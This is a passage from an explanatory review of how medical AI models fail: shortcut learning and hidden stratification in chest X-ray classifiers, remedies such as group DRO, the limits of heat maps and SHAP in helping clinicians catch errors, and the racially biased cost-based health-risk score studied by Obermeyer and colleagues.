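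Some later models performed about as well on outside data as on data from their own hospitals. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 on later patients from the hospital system that supplied the training data, and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside datasets. The model was robust in that its performance barely changed across datasets, but at its fixed threshold it detected only 45% to 52% of the cases.

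### Finding shortcuts with new hospitals and subgroups

External validation exposes a shortcut when the shortcut doesn't predict the disease at the new site. If a marker is correlated with pneumonia in New York but not in Indiana, a model that depends on it will do worse in Indiana. A model can do worse even on new data from the same place. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a COVID-19 model that had an AUC of 0.76 on its original data. The AUC fell to 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution. The second dataset overlapped in time with the first but continued for another 11 months.

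A lower score doesn't show the cause, and scores from different hospitals can be hard to compare fairly because hospitals label images differently. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), researchers trained two networks on NIH images to recognise 14 findings and tested them at Stanford and in Hanoi. The researchers could match only 12 findings across the three sets of labels.

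Many developers still skip external validation. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pneumonia*, a review from May 2026, includes a 2024 model for severe pneumonia whose developers built it from 115 patients at one hospital and did not validate it externally.

A model can also pass the external test by relying on a shortcut that works at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the chest from the front or the back, at new hospitals as well as those that supplied the training data. If either feature is correlated with COVID-19 at both hospitals, the shortcut will raise the external score too.

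Chest drains are a dangerous example. In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space around the lung and can make the lung collapse. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. These drains are easy to see on an X-ray and are used in hospitals everywhere, but a patient who has one is already being treated.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH images. Its overall AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87. A radiologist sorted the test cases by hand and found chest drains in 80% of them. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Drains are a treatment for pneumothorax, so in an emergency department the network would have been weakest on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis.

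The researchers call it hidden stratification when a good average hides poor results in an unlabeled subgroup. It can also happen without a shortcut. A hip fracture model with an AUC of 0.994 detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which people are also more likely to miss.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways to find such groups. Experts can list the important subtypes in advance and label the test images for them, but this takes a lot of work and misses any subtype they didn't think of. A radiologist can also look for a pattern in the model's mistakes, which is how the problem with the drains was discovered. The third method automatically clusters images by the network's internal features. For pneumothorax, 84% of the images in a cluster with few errors had drains, compared with 17% in a cluster with many errors. But on X-rays of bones and joints,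 the clusters barely separated the subtypes the experts had identified.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains part of that weakness. Hospital records may not mention a scanner's settings or other technical differences, so testing by age or sex won't reveal failures that depend on them. Clustering may miss these failures too, because training encourages a network to discard irrelevant differences between images, and the clusters depend on the features that remain.

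Developers can also check the data before building a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that are each trained to recognise one suspected shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 images from the rest, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The check is useful, but it covers only the shortcuts someone thought to look for.

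### Training on the worst group

Once developers know which groups a model performs poorly on, they can change what the training optimises. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a small group has little influence. Suppose a model's loss is 0.1 on the 95% of pneumothorax images with drains and 1.0 on the 5% without, for an average of 0.145. A second model has losses of 0.2 and 0.3, for an average of 0.205. Ordinary training would select the first model because its average is lower, even though the second does far better on the images without drains.

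Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied an alternative called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO:

choose weights θ to minimise the maximum over groups *g* of [ the average of *L*(θ, *x*, *y*) over examples in group *g* ].

*L* is the loss for an image *x* with label *y*. In the invented example, this rule chooses the second model because its worst loss is 0.3, compared with 1.0 for the first. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high, so the group's examples have more influence on the next adjustment.

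The best-known test of group DRO uses Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so a network can use the background as a shortcut. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 63.7% to 91.4% and lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5%. Showing the network each group equally often reached 88.0% on the worst group, so most of the gain didn't require group DRO's new objective.

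Group DRO also needs limits on how closely the network fits its training data. A large network can fit every training image almost perfectly, which leaves almost no loss in any group for the method to reduce. On a set of celebrity faces, group DRO with standard settings scored 41.1% on the worst group, the same as ordinary training. With a strong penalty on large weights, it scored 86.7%.

Another remedy takes less computation because it replaces only the network's last layer. The earlier layers turn a picture into a list of features, and the last layer weighs those features to choose a category. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, discarded the last layer and trained a new one on a small set of pictures with equal numbers from each group. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while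 average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

Retraining the last layer works only if the earlier layers have learned the real features along with the shortcut. They had on Waterbirds, where a network trained with no birds on the "wrong" background scored 38.4% on the worst group, but about 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that the method could also help the worst group on medical images, but that the retrained models remained susceptible to shortcuts.

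Both remedies require someone to know the groups and label at least some examples. For pneumothorax, that means finding out which patients have drains. Hospital records often lack the information needed to define the groups. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) tries to fill this gap by searching for the groups. Until such a search works reliably, the remedies can only repair faults that a diagnostic tool has already found.

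### More hospitals in the training data

Training on data from more hospitals helps in some cases. *Deep learning-based COVID-19 pneumonia classification using chest CT images* (2021) used CT scans from the United States, China, Iran and Russia. Scores for models trained on one dataset fell to almost 0.5, no better than guessing, on a different one, and improved after training on several. Zech and colleagues also saw some benefit in Indiana, where their model trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai data had an AUC of 0.815, compared with 0.725 for the NIH model and 0.756 for the Mount Sinai model, although the small number of cases makes the difference uncertain.

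Pooling images from several hospitals doesn't always improve a model. In *Generalization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a network trained on one hospital's X-rays to detect fluid in the lungs had an external AUC of 0.815, compared with 0.808 after training on two hospitals' images together. The five-cohort experiment suggests that pooling can even do damage when one hospital supplies most of the sick patients and another most of the healthy ones, because the model can then use the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

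To avoid this, DeGrave and Janizek advised in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that every institution should contribute X-rays from patients with and without the disease. They had found that improving the data mattered much more than changing the network's design.

### Plain training is hard to beat

Researchers have developed many methods for helping a model cope with places it has never seen. Some try to make the model's features look the same across all training sites. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on the same seven datasets, using a system called DomainBed. Plain training, when carefully implemented, matched the best methods on all seven.

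Earlier studies had compared methods using different data, networks and rules for choosing the final model. It is easy to make a mistake in that choice. If developers choose among 20 versions of a model by their scores in Indiana, Indiana is no longer an external test. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) recommends plain training with limits on the model's complexity, set by leaving out one training site at a time and testing on it. This keeps the real external data untouched.

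*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled distribution shifts that occur in real applications, including tissue slides from different hospitals. Here too, specialised methods did not consistently beat plain training. These results are compatible with the large gains on Waterbirds, because group DRO was given every group in advance there and was tested on the same four, whereas a new hospital can differ in ways that no training group represents.

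Ordinary accuracy may matter more than the training method. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues compared many models and found that those with higher accuracy on familiar data usually had higher accuracy on shifted data too. Where this relationship holds, and it was often close and predictable, building a better model overall is a reasonable way to prepare for a new site. But the relationship was weaker for the tissue slides, and it reversed in the pneumonia experiment, where the cohort with the best internal AUC had the worst AUC in Indiana. It is least reliable when a strong shortcut produces the high internal score, so hospitals shouldn't use it as a substitute for external validation.

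### Foundation models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images, and adapt it to a particular task. They often do this by fitting a simple classifier to the model's features, much like retraining the last layer. Broader training could make the features less specific to one hospital, but the new classifier can still learn a shortcut from the data used to fit it.

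*Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) compares 18 public models on chest X-rays. Simple classifiers built on these models had an average AUC of 0.767 for detecting a finding and 0.655 for grading its severity. Full retraining might do better, but the weak result on severity matters because hidden stratification can do harm in subtle cases. DeGrave and colleagues had also suggested predicting severity to make shortcuts less useful.

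Foundation models also make external validation harder. According to their developers, at least two of the 18, TorchXRayVision and MedGemma, were trained on chest X-ray collections used in the comparison. A hospital can't treat a public dataset as new to a model that may have trained on it, so it needs images the developer has never had. In practice, these are often the hospital's own.

### From better scores to better care

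None of these studies followed patients to see whether a remedy led to earlier treatment or fewer missed diagnoses. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* describes a stepped-wedge trial that could provide evidence about an X-ray tool in use. Sites begin using the tool at different times, so researchers can compare periods with and without it. The published protocol gives only internal test results, including an AUC of 0.81 for tuberculosis. Even a good outcome would not show whether any particular method for removing shortcuts helped, because the trial evaluates the tool as a whole.

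Regulators have begun to ask for some of the right tests. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends that makers of AI-enabled devices, including image readers, explain how they kept test data independent of development data and report performance in relevant subgroups. The EU's robustness rule should also start applying to many of these products in 2028. To catch the pneumothorax problem, a regulator would have to ask for results on untreated patients, because reporting by age and sex would not have revealed it.

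The evidence on chest X-rays reaches level 2, external validation, while the Waterbirds results are only level 1. Diagnostic tools found the shortcuts, but the training methods for fixing them need group labels that hospitals often lack, and none came with evidence of better care. The audits may still have prevented harm by discouraging hospitals from using bad COVID-19 models, but none of these studies measured this.

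## Explanations meant to help people catch a model's mistakes

Explanation methods show which parts of an input most influenced a model's prediction, in the hope that a person will notice a bad reason and ignore the advice. They are meant to help people such as a doctor who receives a model's opinion on one patient's X-ray and can't test the model at another hospital to see whether it has learned a shortcut. If a pneumonia model has responded to the metal marker beside the patient, for example, a picture that highlights the marker should show this. The US Food and Drug Administration has called for developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

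An explanation can help someone catch a model's mistakes only if it reflects what the model really did and the person understands it and acts on it. Researchers have found problems with both the accuracy of explanations and how people use them.

### Heat maps

A heat map colours each part of a picture by its influence on the model's answer. The simplest kind uses a gradient, as many adversarial attacks do. For each pixel, the software computes how much the score for a category, such as pneumonia, would change if the pixel changed slightly, then highlights the pixels with the largest effects.

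The gradient can miss a feature that matters a great deal. Suppose the score rises with the brightness of one spot until the brightness reaches 1, and then stays flat. At a brightness of 2, a slight change has no effect, so the gradient is zero, even though the score would collapse if the spot went dark. A method called integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a blank picture *b* and changing it gradually into the real picture *x*:

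influence of a pixel = (its value in *x* − its value in *b*) × (its average gradient along the way).

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. The average is 0.5, so the influence is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole score.

Several other methods start from gradients. Grad-CAM uses the network's last image-processing layer instead of the pixels, so it marks broad regions. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works backwards through the network. SmoothGrad averages the maps for many noisy copies of a picture.

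### SHAP and the Shapley value

SHAP is a popular tool for models that use tables of records. It gives each feature a share of the credit for a prediction, based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

Suppose the gas company's model uses only a boiler's age and its pressure reading. For one boiler, the software calculates the predicted risk with each combination of features filled in, averaging over other boilers for any feature left out.

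| Features filled in | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Age only | 20% |
| Pressure only | 14% |
| Both | 40% |

Age adds 10 points if the software fills it in first (from 10% to 20%) and 26 points if it comes after pressure (from 14% to 40%). Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 18 points. Pressure adds 4 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, for an average of 12. The two Shapley values sum to 30 points, the difference between this boiler's risk and the average risk.

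With more features, the calculation averages over every possible order:

Shapley value of feature *i* = average over all orders of [ *v*(features before *i*, and *i*) − *v*(features before *i*) ],

where *v* is the predicted risk with those features filled in. Twenty features have more than two quintillion orders, so practical software uses faster methods.

A Shapley value describes only the model. The 18 points show that the model raised its risk estimate because of the boiler's age, but not whether old boilers really are more dangerous. Shapley values can also mislead when two features carry the same information. If the records list both a boiler's age and its year of installation, the points may be divided between them, making each look less important than age really is to the model.

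### Scrambling the model

A heat map can look convincing and still show almost nothing about how the model works. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the maps. Randomising the weights destroys what a network has learned, so a map that reflects the network's reasoning should change. In another test, they trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training pictures but could only guess on new ones, so their maps should also have looked different from those of networks trained on the correct labels.

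Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and a method combining it with Grad-CAM failed. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random.

Randomising the weights scrambled which pixels integrated gradients marked as counting for or against the answer, but a person could still make out the shape of the bird in the heat map. One reason is that the method multiplies by the pixel values, so the original picture remains visible. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model, and its output looked much like some of the heat maps. This failure is easy to overlook because the outline of a bird seems like a sensible reason to answer "bird".

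A method that passes these tests could still give wrong explanations. The tests show only that its maps depend on the model.

### Shortcuts nobody suspected

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined whether explanations reveal a fault that the user doesn't already suspect. They deliberately trained faulty models on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures for one category. They counted a model as faulty if adding the same signal to pictures from other categories changed its prediction to the marked category more than 85% of the time. In a sound model, this happened less than 10% of the time.

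On pictures with a tag, the faulty models' heat maps highlighted the tag, but so did the maps of sound models. The researchers scored how closely each map matched an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 as a perfect match. On the dog photographs, plain gradient maps scored 0.71 for models that relied on the tag and 0.76 for models that ignored it. An engineer who trusted these maps could easily have rejected a sound model.

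An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may also look only at pictures without one, where the maps gave no clear sign of a problem. None of the heat map methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

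| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Heat maps made people more doubtful about the faulty model, but their rating of 3 meant they were undecided. Only people who had both the warning and the concept test rejected the model. The concept test measures how much a prediction depends on a concept someone named in advance, such as stripes, so it is most useful to someone who already suspects a particular problem.

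*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and argues that some methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. Even if this is right, people might not notice a difference that a computer can measure.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan directly tested whether explanations help people catch a model's mistakes, in a randomised trial published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. In an online survey, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed cases of acute respiratory failure, including the patients' symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

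According to The Hospitalist, each clinician was to assess two patients without help, six with a model's ratings and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. For three of the six, the ratings came from a sound model, and for the other three they came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

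Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. For the biased models, the maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, such as areas of low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought these explanations were obvious and had expected clinicians to stop relying on the model.

| Help from a model | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from no model |
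|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Sound model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Sound model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The biased models mainly led clinicians to diagnose diseases that the patients didn't have. The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, a difference that could be due to chance. The margin of error runs from 2.7 points of further harm to 7.2 points of benefit, so the trial doesn't rule out an effect. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were with no model.

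These figures can be used to estimate roughly how many biased predictions a hospital could tolerate. Without heat maps, clinicians would do worse with the model than without it if more than about 20% of its predictions were biased (2.9 / 14.2). With heat maps, the limit would be about 33% (4.4 / 13.5), though chance may explain much of that improvement. A hospital would also need to know how often its model was biased, and the heat maps didn't help clinicians recognise the bias.

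Clinicians on a hospital ward, unlike participants in an online survey, can examine the patient and ask colleagues. The participants were also younger than the average clinician. Still, the fault was unusually easy to find, since the maps highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease.

### Following bad advice

Researchers use the term over-reliance for people agreeing with a model when it is wrong. This also happens when the model gives no explanations, and it is less common among experienced people but still occurs. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the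 suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

A smaller study, *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, found the opposite pattern, with more experienced clinicians following the advice more often. It had only ten participants, who followed the model's advice 86% of the time on average. The cases the model got wrong also seemed harder, so some of this compliance may have been reasonable.

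Even a completely accurate explanation can make over-reliance worse. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a simple formula. Everyone saw the same estimates from the formula, but only some saw the formula itself, which added $350,000 for each bathroom.

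People who saw a formula with two features were better at predicting its estimates, but they didn't follow good estimates any more closely than people who saw no formula. The formula gave far too high a price for an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and people who saw the formula corrected this mistake less than the others did. The result held in a second experiment with lower prices.

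Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. When the researchers added a note pointing out unusual flats, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. This suggests that an operator might prevent more mistakes by warning people about unusual cases than by showing them how the model works.

### Developers as users

Explanation tools have helped developers find faults in models. Developers have more time than a doctor with a waiting patient, and they can follow up a suspicion with an experiment. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. A closer look at how it worked showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of death. If the pattern of religious visits changed, the model could misjudge which patients were in danger. DeGrave and colleagues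 also used heat maps, among other methods, to find the shortcuts in COVID-19 X-ray models.

Faults like these are easy to recognise once seen. Adebayo and colleagues accept that explanations can confirm a visible shortcut a developer already suspects, and they recommend testing with pictures that contain it.

Professional training doesn't guarantee that a developer will notice a fault. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted income from census data, either explained with SHAP or designed to be easy to read. The researchers had built in six common problems, and participants found 2.5 of them on average. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age. Only four participants questioned the spike. One wrote about it, "Not sure why, but the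 explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw scrambled charts that showed the least important features as the most important. This group had less confidence in the model but considered it about as ready for use as the others did. Kaur and colleagues didn't test a group without the tools, so the tools may still have helped people find more problems than they would have found alone.

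Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 23 data scientists work with SHAP. Novices let the charts guide their exploration and risked relying on them too much, while experts used the charts selectively to check ideas they already had. The novices still scored slightly higher on questions about the model and data (80.9% versus 74.2%), perhaps because they studied the charts more thoroughly.

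### Designs that reduce over-reliance

*Show me the evidence* (2026) explains that some researchers try to help people understand the system, while others try to make them consider the evidence for themselves. One way to encourage this independent thinking is to ask for a person's own judgement before showing them the model's. In one of the flat-price experiments, people gave their own estimates first, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than people in the earlier experiments had. This is only suggestive, because the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to give an estimate first.

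Vasconcelos (2022) argues in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the pay all affected over-reliance on the AI, and explanations reduced it in some conditions. On this account, a good explanation makes the answer easier to check. A heat map often doesn't, because a doctor who sees a highlighted patch of lung still has to work out whether it shows disease.

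Explanations have improved decisions in some other experiments. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed a study in which people tried to spot deceptive texts, and all three types of explanation reliably helped. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study that gave clinicians both correct and incorrect advice. With explanations, they were better overall at accepting the correct advice and rejecting the incorrect advice. The Jabbour trial therefore shows that a hospital can't assume an explanation will work, but not that every explanation fails.

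### Averages across many studies

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 27 articles on classification tasks and found that, on average, adding explanations to a model's advice brought only a small extra gain in comparisons involving 7,706 people. Studies at higher risk of bias reported larger gains, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates only eight studies, about 16% of those it assessed, as at low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with a model, and 88.5% with both the model and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

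Average accuracy can also rise while people catch fewer mistakes. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. People accept 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, so they answer 72 + 4 = 76 questions correctly. If explanations lead them to accept 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, their score rises to 81 + 2 = 83, but they catch two of the ten mistakes instead of four. Some experiments can't detect this. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, tested only cases in which the model's advice was correct.

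Research on generative AI is somewhat more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to combine results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two on its own. Gains over people working alone were larger when the AI gave an explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this last result as exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways.

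People may also need to find out when they have followed bad advice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) found only ten studies that gave participants feedback on their performance during the main task. Hospitals often learn the correct diagnosis later, so they could give clinicians this feedback on real cases.

The trial with clinicians reaches level 3 (simulated decisions), while the tests of the heat maps are level 1. In the trial, the heat maps exposed the model's fault, but clinicians still followed the model. Developers have used explanations to find faults before patients were at risk, but none of these studies measured whether that prevented any harm.

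## A health-risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

A model can also do harm while predicting its label accurately. Hospitals across the United States used a commercial risk score to find patients who needed extra care, but the score predicted how much each patient's care would cost. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score.

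### How hospitals used the score

Care management programmes give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments with a primary care doctor. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals have to choose who gets in. The large academic hospital in the study automatically identified patients for its programme if their risk score was higher than that of 97% of patients. If a patient's score was higher than that of 55% of patients, the hospital asked their doctor to consider enrolling them.

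The score came from Impact Pro, a product of UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). By industry estimates, health systems and insurers used such tools on about 200 million people a year.

Ideally, such a tool would predict how much each patient would benefit from the programme, but no hospital record contains that. According to *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), the developers assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and used the cost of care to measure need. The model took one year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and past costs but not race, and predicted the patient's total medical costs in the next year.

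### Equal scores, unequal illness

If the score measures need, Black and White patients with the same score should be equally ill on average. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore tested whether, at each score *R*,

average of *H* among Black patients with score *R* = average of *H* among White patients with score *R*,

where *H* is a measure of health, such as the number of active chronic conditions. This is a test of calibration, but against illness instead of the label the model was trained on. They applied it to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

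The score failed as a measure of illness because Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings, which don't depend on a doctor's diagnosis, also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at equal scores.

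To see how this affected selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the patients' actual health in the year the score was supposed to predict, which no model could know in advance. The 46.5% therefore shows how large the gap was, but a repaired model might not reach it.

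### Why an accurate prediction was biased

The score looked fair when the researchers compared it with costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to incur $5,147 in costs and White patients $4,995.

Both results can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The difference was still $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients can have trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work. Distrust of the health system and doctors' biases may also contribute.

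Suppose, using invented numbers, that hospitals spend $2,000 a year per chronic condition on White patients and $1,600 on Black patients. A model that predicts cost perfectly, with a threshold of $8,000, will select White patients with four conditions (4 × $2,000) but Black patients only if they have five (5 × $1,600). In general,

number of conditions at a given score = predicted cost / spending per condition.

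The group that receives less care for each condition therefore has to be sicker to reach the threshold. A more accurate model would not fix this, because the $8,000 predictions are already correct. Leaving race out of the model wouldn't either, because records of past treatment and costs reflect the lower spending.

### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. They tested each on the held-out third of the data and looked at the patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile.

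| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The group then accounted for less of the hospital's total spending, 12.1% instead of 16.5%, but for almost the same share of avoidable costs, which are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. Avoidable costs matter more to a hospital trying to save money, because these programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies. For that goal, avoidable cost is a better label than total cost, and using it would also have selected more Black patients.

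The experiment corrected only the second of the developers' two substitutions, the use of cost in place of need. It didn't test whether the sickest patients benefit most from the programme. Someone with a few poorly controlled conditions might gain more from a nurse's help than someone with many conditions that are already under control.

### What doctors added

Susan Morse reported for Healthcare Finance News that Optum called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems select patients using many kinds of data besides cost. The hospital's enrolment records provide some evidence on this, because its doctors also saw information from patients' medical records and insurance claims.

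Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the hospital had picked people at random from those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and the difference could be due to chance. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised it to 26.9%. The doctors' choices didn't favour sicker patients overall either. Those who enrolled accounted for 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 3.4% under random selection and 6.4% under selection by predicted health.

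Other factors, such as eligibility rules, also affected enrolment, so doctors may have used better judgement than these figures suggest. But at this hospital, human review corrected very little of the bias.

### The repair and what became of it

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its own national data from 3,695,943 people with commercial insurance. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

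That figure describes a change in predictions on past data. It doesn't show that any patient received more care or became healthier. In 2019 the team hoped to include the improvements in a future version of the product.

In a letter that October, New York regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. The company replied that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to the Star Tribune. The model did predict cost well, but the complaint was about using cost to decide who needed care.

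When senators asked Obermeyer about the outcome in February 2024, he said it was "not totally clear" whether the company was still selling the original version or the rebuilt one (Senate Finance Committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*, 2024). None of the companies selling such tools had publicly disavowed them. In his written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024), Obermeyer said that many of the biased algorithms were still in use.

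Buyers may find it hard to check whether a score predicts illness or cost. Optum's undated product page, *Impact Pro for analyzing future health risk*, describes the software as a way to find the people who will benefit most from health programmes by "predicting future risk", which could mean either. Obermeyer told the senators that developers should have to state which one their model predicts. Buyers also could not rely on the federal health department, which did not yet oversee the use of these systems, according to *Wyden Statement at Finance Committee Hearing on AI in Health Care* (Wyden, 2024).

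### Checking for a bad label

Obermeyer and five co-authors later worked with dozens of organisations to look for similar faults. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in their experience, models trained on the wrong label were far more common than models that had the right label but predicted it badly for some groups. Routine accuracy tests can't detect a wrong label because they use that label as the correct answer. Someone has to decide what the model should predict and then find data on it.

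Once such data exist, the test is simple. Milliman (2020), a consulting firm, repeated it on two of its own diagnosis-based risk models and found no indication of racial bias. Although the firm was testing products it sells, its work shows that a company can run this check without outside researchers.

A diagnostic tool called AEquity may reduce the data needed. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that, with only 1,024 patients, the tool could identify the least biased of the three labels in the care management data. It can choose a better label only if someone supplies one.

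When no good label is available, using fewer inputs sometimes helps. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives the example of a model trained to predict arrests, which courts use as a stand-in for crime. If two people have equally long arrest records and one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person probably committed fewer crimes but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest but can worsen its predictions of crime.

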